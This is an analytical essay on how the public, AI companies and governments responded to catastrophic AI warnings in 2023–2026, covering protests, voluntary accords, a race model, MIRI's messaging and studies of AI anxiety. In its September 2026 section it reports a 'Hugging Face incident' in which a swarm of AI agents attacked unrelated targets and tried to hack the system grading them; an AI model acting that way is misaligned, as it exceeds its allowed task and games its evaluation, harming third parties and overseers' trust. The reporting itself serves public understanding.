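In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk incorporated a new laboratory, xAI, that month.

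The Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement on May 30. Eight days later Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that the UK would host the first global summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test such models.

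The British AI summit that followed the extinction statement is probably the best example of a catastrophic warning followed by government action. But before the statement, ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and in April 2023 the British government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models. Sunak also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. The statement may have influenced the summit's agenda more than the decision to hold it.

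The momentum did not last. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the final declaration. The same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### September 2026

The second period began on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both it and OpenAI, a previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. The post had 104 million views a day later, according to Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026).

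On September 9 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. His statement was close to a warning without a remedy, the kind that theories of fear appeals disagree about, and he was unusually well placed to judge the problem.

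On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computers.

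Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. None required a halt to training. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk expressed support.

On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes prison terms of up to 20 years and defines superintelligence broadly enough to cover systems that only match human abilities across many tasks.

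When asked about extinction on September 11, President Donald Trump said he had no concerns about it and warned instead about losing the AI race. Soon afterwards, he called fears of extinction a hoax.

### Did the public do anything?

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay from October, describes these events and concludes, "Nothing happened." It describes huge petitions, pressure on Congress and consumer boycotts as the expected response. Its most specific evidence is a February 28 march of about 300 people past AI companies' offices in London. But the march took place six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how the public responded to the September warnings.

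Later protests are a better test. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) and *'Freeze AI Now'* (KQED, 2026) each describe a protest of about two dozen people. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports larger numbers in November and December.

| Date in 2026 | Protest | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | March past AI offices, London | about 300 | SmarterArticles |
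| September 17 | "Stop the AI Race", San Francisco | about 24 | Torrez |
| October 20 | OpenAI's office, San Francisco, part of a national walkout | about 24 | KQED |
| November 21 | PauseAI rally | about 1,000 | Mills |
| December 5 | March Against the Machines, London | hundreds | Mills |

PauseAI, which campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, described its November rally as its largest so far. The rally was about three times the size of the February march, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings left campaigners too hopeless to turn up. Attendance was still tiny compared with the number of people who say they are worried. The October walkout took place in 50 cities and on college campuses, so its total attendance was much higher than the San Francisco figure suggests. If all 50 places had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been about 1,200.

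Only some of this was a response to fear of extinction. The clearest case is a September protest outside Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners there demanded stronger safeguards after Hubinger's estimate. But Pull The Plug, which organised the December march with Extinction Rebellion, invited people to protest about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres. Some marchers carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us", but others could have come without fearing extinction.

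The October walkout also drew on several causes. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, launched in August, before Coxon resigned. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the Women's March. Such a coalition can bring in people whom an extinction warning would not reach, so turnout is a poor measure of how many people acted because of one.

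#### What a headcount misses

A count of marchers leaves out people who signed a petition, wrote to a legislator, joined a campaign group or gave money. Weekly totals for those actions before and after September 8 would be a much better test of the claim that nothing happened, since they would also show whether any increase lasted. A jump in searches for "AI extinction" would be weaker evidence, because people may search for a subject to reassure themselves.

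Petition totals alone can also be misleading. The 30,000 signatures on the 2023 letter came from people worldwide over an extended period, including researchers who already shared its aims. Signing also takes so little effort that a large total is weak evidence of how many signers would do more. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, most of the people who had said they were willing to sign did not.

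SmarterArticles treats continued use of chatbots as a sign that people's fear has no effect on them. But one person quitting has almost no effect on how fast companies develop AI, so a frightened person could sensibly keep using chatbots and support a law instead. Ten weeks after Hubinger's estimate, investors bought about $81 billion of shares in Anthropic's initial public offering, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). An investor who expected a catastrophe could similarly still buy the shares, believing that refusing alone would not prevent it.

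#### The nuclear freeze as a yardstick

*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) compares the AI campaign with the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s. In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Just over two years later, an estimated 1 million people marched in New York to support a freeze.

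The PauseAI rally drew 1,000 people, far fewer than the 1982 march, but it took place less than three months after the September warnings. Even the 1982 march drew fewer than one in 200 of the about 230 million people in the United States. Fiske found that most people did nothing about nuclear war, yet the antinuclear movement was enormous. A warning can therefore help start a mass movement even if it doesn't change the typical person's behaviour.

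The freeze campaign also gave people something easy to do. In 1980 organisers in western Massachusetts put the proposal on the ballot in three state Senate districts, and it won 59% of the vote in areas that Ronald Reagan carried. Later ballots covered about a third of the American electorate. A voter could support a freeze in a few seconds, on a fixed date, and see the result the next day. AI campaigners have mostly asked people to attend protests, which takes far more effort and doesn't count how many people agree.

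### Why data centres are easier to fight

People who oppose a data centre near their homes usually know who will decide whether it gets built. In August 2025, after weeks of public opposition, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against Project Blue, a large proposed data centre. Residents needed to persuade only four of the council's seven members. A campaigner for an AI treaty has to influence several governments, at least one of which does not answer to voters.

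Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centers, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 American states. It estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025. Some of those delays probably had other causes as well, such as a shortage of electricity.

This roughly fits the research on efficacy. The danger is close, the date of the decision is set, and opponents can point to other towns that won. Residents also have less reason to leave the work to others, because they would live with the noise and higher bills themselves. But we can't infer from their success how they would respond to a warning about extinction. In polls, most opponents cite electricity costs and water use, and someone who wants a quieter neighbourhood may be happy for the company to build elsewhere.

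The main weakness of local opposition as a way to reduce the risk of extinction is that developers can work around it. After the vote in Tucson, the developer pursued the project without the city. A local victory slows AI only if companies can't find another site quickly, or if many places refuse at once. Sanders had already tried to turn local opposition into a national policy when he became the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on building data centres (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*).

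### What institutions did

Companies and governments did far more than the public in those three months, although most of it was voluntary.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Anthropic promises outside evaluators access like that of employees | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill | Nobody, unless Congress passes it |
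| September 29 | Trump and six AI companies sign a safety accord | The signatories, voluntarily |
| November 30 | Anthropic delays training its next model | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| November 30 | OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Nobody, unless laboratories agree |

The White House accord is the most surprising action in this section, because Trump had just dismissed the fear of extinction. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It has no legal force, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

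But the accord was hardly a change of direction. At the same event, Trump backed building more data centres (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The US and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents in September, but by October 2 Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

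Congress moved least. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress and lawmakers could not agree even on milder rules. The bill still gave frightened insiders a way to act. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, was extremely pessimistic but not fatalistic, since he endorsed the bill while calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

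#### Six weeks or three days?

The November 30 announcements came closest to slowing AI development itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators, as promised in September.

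The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Such a small effect makes sense because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and so does other companies' work. Forecasts like this depend on uncertain assumptions, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of at least ten for the delay to postpone those capabilities by even a month.

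OpenAI's proposal could matter more, but only if other companies accept it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on successive limits and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that this measure would be easy to game. Both companies supported slowing down in principle but disagreed about how to verify it.

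So institutions did act. But by early December the announcements had produced no binding federal limit on how capable an AI system may be, and the best available estimate is that they caused only a few days' delay.

### Why the order of events doesn't show the cause

Much of what followed Coxon and Hubinger's warnings was under way before they spoke. Sanders and Casar announced their plan on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, and linked it to a series of AI-powered cyberattacks. Amodei had argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that political institutions were too slow for AI. Irreplaceable was already organising in August.

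The Hugging Face incident is a strong rival explanation. Amodei cites it as one of two reasons for the September proposal and does not cite the resignation. An executive might not want to admit being influenced by an employee who had just quit, but the incident also made conservatives in focus groups take catastrophic risks more seriously, so it plausibly influenced the proposal.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. A company in the lead benefits from rules that keep rivals from overtaking it. Amodei could have this commercial motive and still be sincerely worried, but the motive makes a company's call for a slowdown weak evidence that a frightening message changed anyone's mind there.

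American politicians had the November 3 midterms to consider, and Casar had already urged Democrats to become "AI populists" and defend workers against billionaires. A politician with no fear of extinction might have introduced the same bill to win votes. Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards in mid-September, when the subject was widely covered in the news, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) shows.

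Experts issued catastrophic warnings in 2023, and Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, but no leading company delayed a model in response. In 2026, similar warnings coincided with a serious incident and rapid progress, and companies responded within weeks. This comparison is limited evidence that warnings alone were not enough. They may still have mattered, because people who have already heard that AI agents could escape human control understand what it means when some do.

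Amodei offers another explanation for the difference, arguing that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Slowing down in 2026 would give researchers something useful to study. If that is right, companies ignored the earlier warnings partly because a pause seemed pointless, which is low response efficacy rather than low fear, and the idea became more convincing only when the technology changed.

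### When fear leads people to build AI faster

Some people who took the danger seriously responded by founding AI companies. In February 2015 Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Musk, in an email later made public through a lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with several others that December.

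In 2023 Altman also said that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about superintelligence, was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing an opponent, and the founders had other motives, including ambition and scientific curiosity. But the 2015 email was private and written before the company existed, so it is better evidence of motive than a founder's later recollection.

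Anthropic has a similar history. Amodei writes that its founders hoped to reduce overall risk by building AI carefully and pressing competitors to adopt the same practices. He also admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

These founders believed that the danger was real and that they personally could reduce it, so they acted much as Witte's model would predict. Founding a careful laboratory counts as protective action because its purpose is to reduce the danger, whether or not it succeeds. A study that recorded only whether people acted on a warning would count founding a laboratory and protesting against it as equal successes.

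Coxon argued that the same reasoning keeps researchers inside the laboratories at work. They see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Trump's worry about losing the AI race is the same idea applied to countries. In each case people fear a rival as well as the technology, and a warning about one can add to the pressure from the other.

#### A model of the race

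Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when fear of losing control would make two rival countries pause instead of race. In their model, a country weighs the advantage of winning against the harm a catastrophe would do to both sides. A country that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe.

A simplified version with invented odds shows how the choice can change. Suppose the countries are equally matched, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of winning, provided that nothing goes wrong. Its expected payoff is

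0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15 × cost of catastrophe

If both countries race, each runs a separate 15% risk of catastrophe, so they avoid one about 72% of the time. The table shows the better choice for one country, with the expected payoffs of the better and worse choices in brackets.

| Cost of catastrophe | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race (0.62 against 0.50) | Race (0.08 against −0.07) |
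| 2 | Pause (0.50 against 0.47) | Race (−0.19 against −0.22) |
| 3 | Pause (0.50 against 0.32) | Pause (−0.37 against −0.47) |

When catastrophe seems only as bad as winning is good, both countries race. When it seems three times as bad as that, both pause whatever the other does. In the middle row, each country wants to do what its rival does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause. In that case, even a leader who fully believes the warnings will race if convinced that the rival won't stop.

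Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more realistic because leaders' estimates of the potential harm are rising. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, but the argument does not depend on their politics. It implies that a catastrophic warning can help persuade governments to pause, but that a warning that China is about to win can undo this effect by making victory seem more valuable or a Chinese pause less likely.

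The weak point in this argument is the assumption that every additional competitor adds risk. Amodei founded Anthropic on the opposite assumption, that a careful competitor makes the race safer. If he is right, a researcher who starts a laboratory out of fear may be doing what a good warning should encourage. But if the new laboratory speeds up its competitors, and this adds more risk than its safety practices remove, the warning has made the danger worse by persuading a capable person to act.

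## Accounts of people who live with the belief

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have left university to work on the problem, stopped saving for retirement or thought about buying land. Others describe despair, and a very small number have turned to threats or violence.

These accounts are a poor guide to how common each response is. Suppose a warning convinces 1,000 people, of whom 20 take jobs in AI safety, 80 become depressed and 900 carry on as before. A journalist who interviews staff at safety organisations will conclude that the warning produces action, while a therapist will conclude that it produces despair. Neither will meet many of the 900. It is also hard to tell from an account whether the warning caused the response, because anxious people may seek out frightening material, and someone who quits a job over AI may have disliked it anyway.

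### Leaving university and giving up equity

In August 2025, Forbes reported that Alice Blair, who had enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two years earlier, had left for fear of not living long enough to graduate. Blair became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might deceive people. Kaufman was worried about the risks but also found the work interesting. Kaufman's brother, roommate and girlfriend had taken leave from Harvard for similar reasons and had gone to work at OpenAI, which builds AI systems.

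Leaving a degree is a sacrifice, so it is better evidence of commitment than a survey answer. The same is true of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which came two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But Coxon, Blair and Kaufman all had skills that AI companies or safety organisations wanted, so their sense of efficacy was probably much higher than that of Ron Theusch, the truck driver who saw nothing he could do.

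### Pensions and land

Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has not paid into his retirement account for about ten years. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left. He has stopped preparing for a future he doesn't expect, but he still works full-time to prevent extinction, and said that it was not inevitable and that he was doing all he could to stop it.

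Whether someone pays into a pension is therefore a bad test of fatalism. It isn't a clear test of pessimism either, because some people expect AI to make savings unnecessary. Dan Hendrycks told The Atlantic in 2025 that by the time he could draw on retirement funds, he expected everything to be fully automated, "if we're around". The title of *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a personal essay on a forum for effective altruists, suggests that not saving can spread through a workplace. The essay describes fear of AI as a storm that begins as vague clouds and closes in over several years. The clouds retreat a little when a friend reassures the writer that powerful AI is at least 40 years away.

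Coxon told the BBC that some former colleagues were making private plans too. Hougaard's *Forlod sit job i protest* (2026) reports that several worried every day about the consequences of their work, and that others had considered buying land because they feared instability. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) describes the land as rural property and the plans as backups in case the worst happens soon.

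Land would be no use if AI killed everyone, so people who consider buying it must be thinking of a disaster that some people survive, such as an attack on the internet that empties the shops. They resemble the survivalists of the 1980s in this respect, but they work for the companies they are worried about. These reports are second-hand, and considering a purchase is only the third rung of the ladder.

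In an interview carried by The Bhutanese, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among other colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible. They are fatalistic about the race, but they think careful work might help to prevent a catastrophe. Coxon had just rejected that choice, and the people who made it might describe it more favourably.

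### "Death with Dignity"

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI, which he co-founded, had adopted a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He argued that people would almost certainly fail to make superintelligent AI safe, and that they should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Yudkowsky ended the post by saying it was all an April Fool's joke, but a colleague later explained, with his approval, that as far as the colleague knew, only the title and that ending were jokes.

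The post is about as pessimistic as a text can be while still asking people to try. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He therefore proposed a different measure of success, the logarithm of the odds of survival:

odds = chance of survival ÷ chance of extinction

dignity gained, in bits = log₂(new odds ÷ old odds)

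Each doubling of the odds is worth one bit, however low they were to begin with.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points | Dignity gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1 bit |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 1 bit |

By this measure, a researcher in the second row has achieved as much as one in the first. The second researcher's gain in probability is far smaller, though with eight billion people alive it would still save eight million lives on average.

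The post assumes that effort changes the odds, so it is not strictly fatalistic. But its opening summary calls survival "unattainable", and a reader who stopped there would come away believing that effort can't change the outcome.

Yudkowsky also wrote that he himself was now "trying a little less hard", after fighting hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50% and burning himself out to some degree. We would expect this from someone who still judges effort by how many percentage points it adds to the chance of survival.

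Yudkowsky did not withdraw for good. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made politicians more willing to discuss extinction, MIRI turned towards policy and public opinion, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. Yudkowsky was still very pessimistic, but this approach seemed less hopeless to him than the technical research. His career is only one case, but it fits the view that people's willingness to act depends more on whether they think acting could help than on the size of the threat.

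#### How readers took it

The post drew hundreds of comments, and some readers said it had motivated them. One had concluded from the post and a technical report that nobody knew what to do, and had therefore decided to try to solve the problem. Asked about plans, this reader said they had set aside four days to think about it and expected it to remain a hobby because there were no suitable organisations nearby. Another agreed and wrote of deciding to "somewhat radically re-orient my life". A third distinguished pessimism from fatalism, saying that the thought of dying soon was motivating but that they would probably go into art if the chance of success were literally zero.

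Other readers reacted badly. In one of the most prominent replies, a reader wrote that aiming for dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". Another had cried over the post and guessed, without data, that the idea of doom badly hurt 10% to 40% of AI researchers. A third could not see how the post would make anyone happier or more productive.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a response posted soon afterwards, agrees with Yudkowsky that people should do whatever most improves the odds but calls his framing "demotivating and depressing", so the disagreement is almost entirely about morale. Its alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plays as if one of them will come. The writer was very confident that talk of dying was counterproductive for them personally,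 but much less sure that thinking about "outs" would suit everyone. In the comments, the writer added that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. This is a second-hand report about one unnamed person, but the warnings were meant to encourage that person's work.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* takes the opposite view, that the post helps people overcome paralysis. It argues that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, and either lie in bed depressed or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures. If so, the post may have helped readers who had already lost hope and harmed those who hadn't. Nobody measured how either group felt beforehand, and readers who gave up on the subject had little reason to comment.

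A climate activist in the group Scientist Rebellion said in the same discussion that members had become too depressed to act, which was one of the main threats to the campaign. The group responded with training and by asking members which useful tasks they could keep up for another decade. The activist said that burnout had fallen and that optimism had turned out to be unnecessary. AI safety organisations could test the same approach on their own staff fairly cheaply.

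### Studies of existential anxiety

*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) is the one peer-reviewed survey focused on this kind of anxiety. It covered 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023 and reported that 96% feared death, 92.7% were anxious about meaninglessness and 87.7% felt guilt.

These figures don't show that nearly everyone was terrified of AI. The researchers took a general questionnaire with 13 yes-or-no items, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", and added "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" to the start of each. Many people are anxious about death for reasons unrelated to AI, and no comparison group answered the items without the added words. Almost half the participants had never heard of recent developments such as ChatGPT.

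The scoring also raised the totals, because a person apparently counted as having a concern if either of two items indicated it. 82% answered "no" to "I know life has meaning", which is hard to believe of any general population. Perhaps the added words confused people, or the researchers recorded the answers incorrectly. The participants were volunteers recruited through social media. The survey excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental disorder, so it left out many of the people a frightening message might affect most.

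Most research on "AI anxiety" concerns worries other than catastrophe. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* uses a 21-item scale that covers learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, social effects such as dependence, and unease about humanlike machines. None of the four parts is about extinction. A student could score high because of worries about coursework and employment, so a rise in scores would not show that catastrophic warnings had frightened anyone.

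Clinicians have begun to treat fear of catastrophe as a separate category. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, describes it as distress about large future threats that are hard to predict, influence or control. The review suggests that warnings from prominent experts and media stories may strengthen these fears, especially in people who tolerate uncertainty badly or tend to interpret uncertain events as catastrophes. It gives a plausible account of who is vulnerable but does not estimate how many people are.

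Therapists normally treat a tendency to expect catastrophe as a bias to correct. This is harder when a patient puts the chance of extinction at 10%, which Hinton has called a reasonable figure. A therapist can still help such a patient sleep and work without settling whether the figure is right.

Journalists who cover AI describe a milder unease. Forlini (2026), giving a reporter's impression, wrote that Coxon's post was one more that left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", and complained that it offered no guidance on what people were supposed to do. Witte made the same complaint about risk messages with no recommended action.

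### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after learning that an activist had reportedly expressed interest in physically harming employees, WIRED reported. The activist had helped found Stop AI, a group that blockades AI companies' offices. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. It expelled him, warned the police and AI companies, and restated its commitment to nonviolence.

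In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. According to the Associated Press, prosecutors said he was carrying a document that discussed the danger AI poses to humanity. His public defender said he had been in a mental health crisis. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the man had joined its public online chat server but had no role in the organisation.

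Violence counts here as neither protective action nor fatalism. An attacker may sincerely intend to reduce the danger, but violence harms people, and AI companies can carry on without any one executive. A fatalist, who thinks nothing can change the outcome, would have no reason to attack anyone. Advocates who try to counter despair by telling people that the outcome depends on them therefore also need to say which actions they mean.

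Some readers of "Death with Dignity" saw this risk in 2022. One reader argued that people should break ethical rules if that improved the odds of survival by even one in 100,000. Others replied that people judge such tiny chances badly, and often make things worse when they think they are helping. Yudkowsky argues in the post that desperate schemes rarely work and take resources from better ones. In the discussion of "outs", a commenter expected most readers to respond well but worried that "it doesn't take many" to do serious harm.

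Soares does support force by governments. Gioino reports that Soares could imagine favouring American air strikes on Canadian data centres that had a real chance of producing superintelligence, much as the United States has bombed Iranian uranium plants. A state enforcing a ban is very different from a person with a petrol bomb, but someone in a crisis may not see the difference. Two cases can't show whether such remarks make attacks more likely. Measuring average effects on attitudes wouldn't show it either, because a message could calm thousands of readers and still provoke one to attack.

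## How researchers and advocates choose their message

Organisations that warn about AI have publicly explained why they chose their message, and most defend it by predicting what will make people act. The experiments, polls and events described so far provide a partial check on those predictions.

### Say the worst plainly

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI explains that it aims to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. It expects ordinary politics to reduce a weaker proposal to "ineffective compromises", so it thinks politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, it asks governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch", the agreements and controls they would need to halt development later.

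MIRI gives three reasons for refusing to soften its message. Many organisations already offer a diplomatic version, though MIRI says many of their staff privately share its view. Audiences are numb to political performance and can tell when someone is manipulating them. And MIRI's request is so large that only the full message could justify it.

Roniger's experiment offers some evidence for the last reason, since support for a pause was highest after the frightening article, while support for a regulatory agency was highest after the hopeful one. People may also judge a danger by the size of the request that comes with it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that it seems "fishy" to say everyone could die and then ask for annual reports. Foster reacted similarly to the advice that people respond to the end of the world by making a phone call.

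Soares's example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to name extinction as the danger and to demand enforceable rules. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were attacking AI regulation as helping China or established companies, which he took to mean they had not grasped that the bill was about extinction. He admits that the veto was consistent with both views.

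The friend's case has stronger support in SB 53, a milder bill that California went on to pass in 2025. It requires leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. But it doesn't limit what a company may build, which is the sort of compromise MIRI was worried about.

Soares's main evidence that bluntness works is the praise his book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Most of the people they asked who work in AI declined to comment, as did most of the elected officials. This suggests that talk of extinction doesn't repel security professionals, but they think about disasters as part of their job, so other readers may react differently. Praising a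 book is also a much smaller commitment than backing a worldwide shutdown.

MIRI mainly asks ordinary readers to talk to friends and family about the risk. It also asks them to vote with the risk in mind, and leaves protests to other groups. Starting a conversation is one of the few things that Roniger's frightening article made people slightly more willing to do. But MIRI explains little about how these conversations would lead to a global shutdown, so the weak point is response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action would work.

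MIRI also chose not to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it thinks it will be too late by the time anyone can show the worst ones. That may have been a mistake. An account of the Hugging Face incident seemed to persuade conservatives in focus groups, even though executives' warnings had not, and a demonstration could have shown the same kind of early sign. MIRI does support other groups that build them.

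### Lead with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, accept that AI could cause extinction but say this argument fails with the public. They argue that when voters care little about an issue, lobbyists and officials decide it, and that this currently favours faster AI development. They conclude that advocates need to make AI matter to voters and should start with what voters already worry about.

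They point to worldwide internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine. They acknowledge that search data are volatile. Looking up the news after a child's death also requires far less of a parent than campaigning for a law.

Their ranking of messages had no control group, so a later randomised trial is more useful. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act on them. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a technology entrepreneur's forum post that argues for emphasising near-term harms, describes the trial.

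| Harm | Score on the willingness index |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index is probably relative. If so, extinction's score of 14 puts it far behind the others but doesn't show whether reading about extinction made people more or less willing to act than reading nothing. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post gives only the total, so it is unclear which harm prompted people to sign.

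The trial supports the general advice to start with concerns close to home more strongly than it supports the choice of jobs. Jobs came first in the American ranking, but that ranking did not include environmental damage, which came well ahead of jobs in Britain.

The post makes a weaker argument when it compares the roughly 300 people at PauseAI's February march with the 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, because marching takes much more effort than signing.

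#### Do people move from near harms to catastrophe?

Trippenbach and colleagues want rules made in response to near-term harms to reduce catastrophic risk as well. They call this pathway "contingent" and offer no data on whether people follow it. Their main analogy is the environmental movement, which joined separate worries about air, wildlife and energy into one agenda. They describe the analogy as a heuristic, not a prediction. Whether the pathway works depends heavily on the measure.

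| Measure | Why someone worried about near harms might want it | Would it reduce catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits on companion chatbots | To protect children | Hardly at all |
| Safety tests before release | To catch chatbots that encourage suicide | Yes, if testers also look for dangerous abilities |
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | To expose harm that companies hide | Partly |
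| A worldwide ban on superintelligence | To avoid being replaced at work | Yes, if governments enforce it |

People may not need persuading to support the measures in the two middle rows, since the Engagious focus groups backed similar measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves describe the risk in the first row, which is that a symbolic rule satisfies the public and the campaign stalls. MIRI's request is in the last row, and a worry about children gives people little reason to support it.

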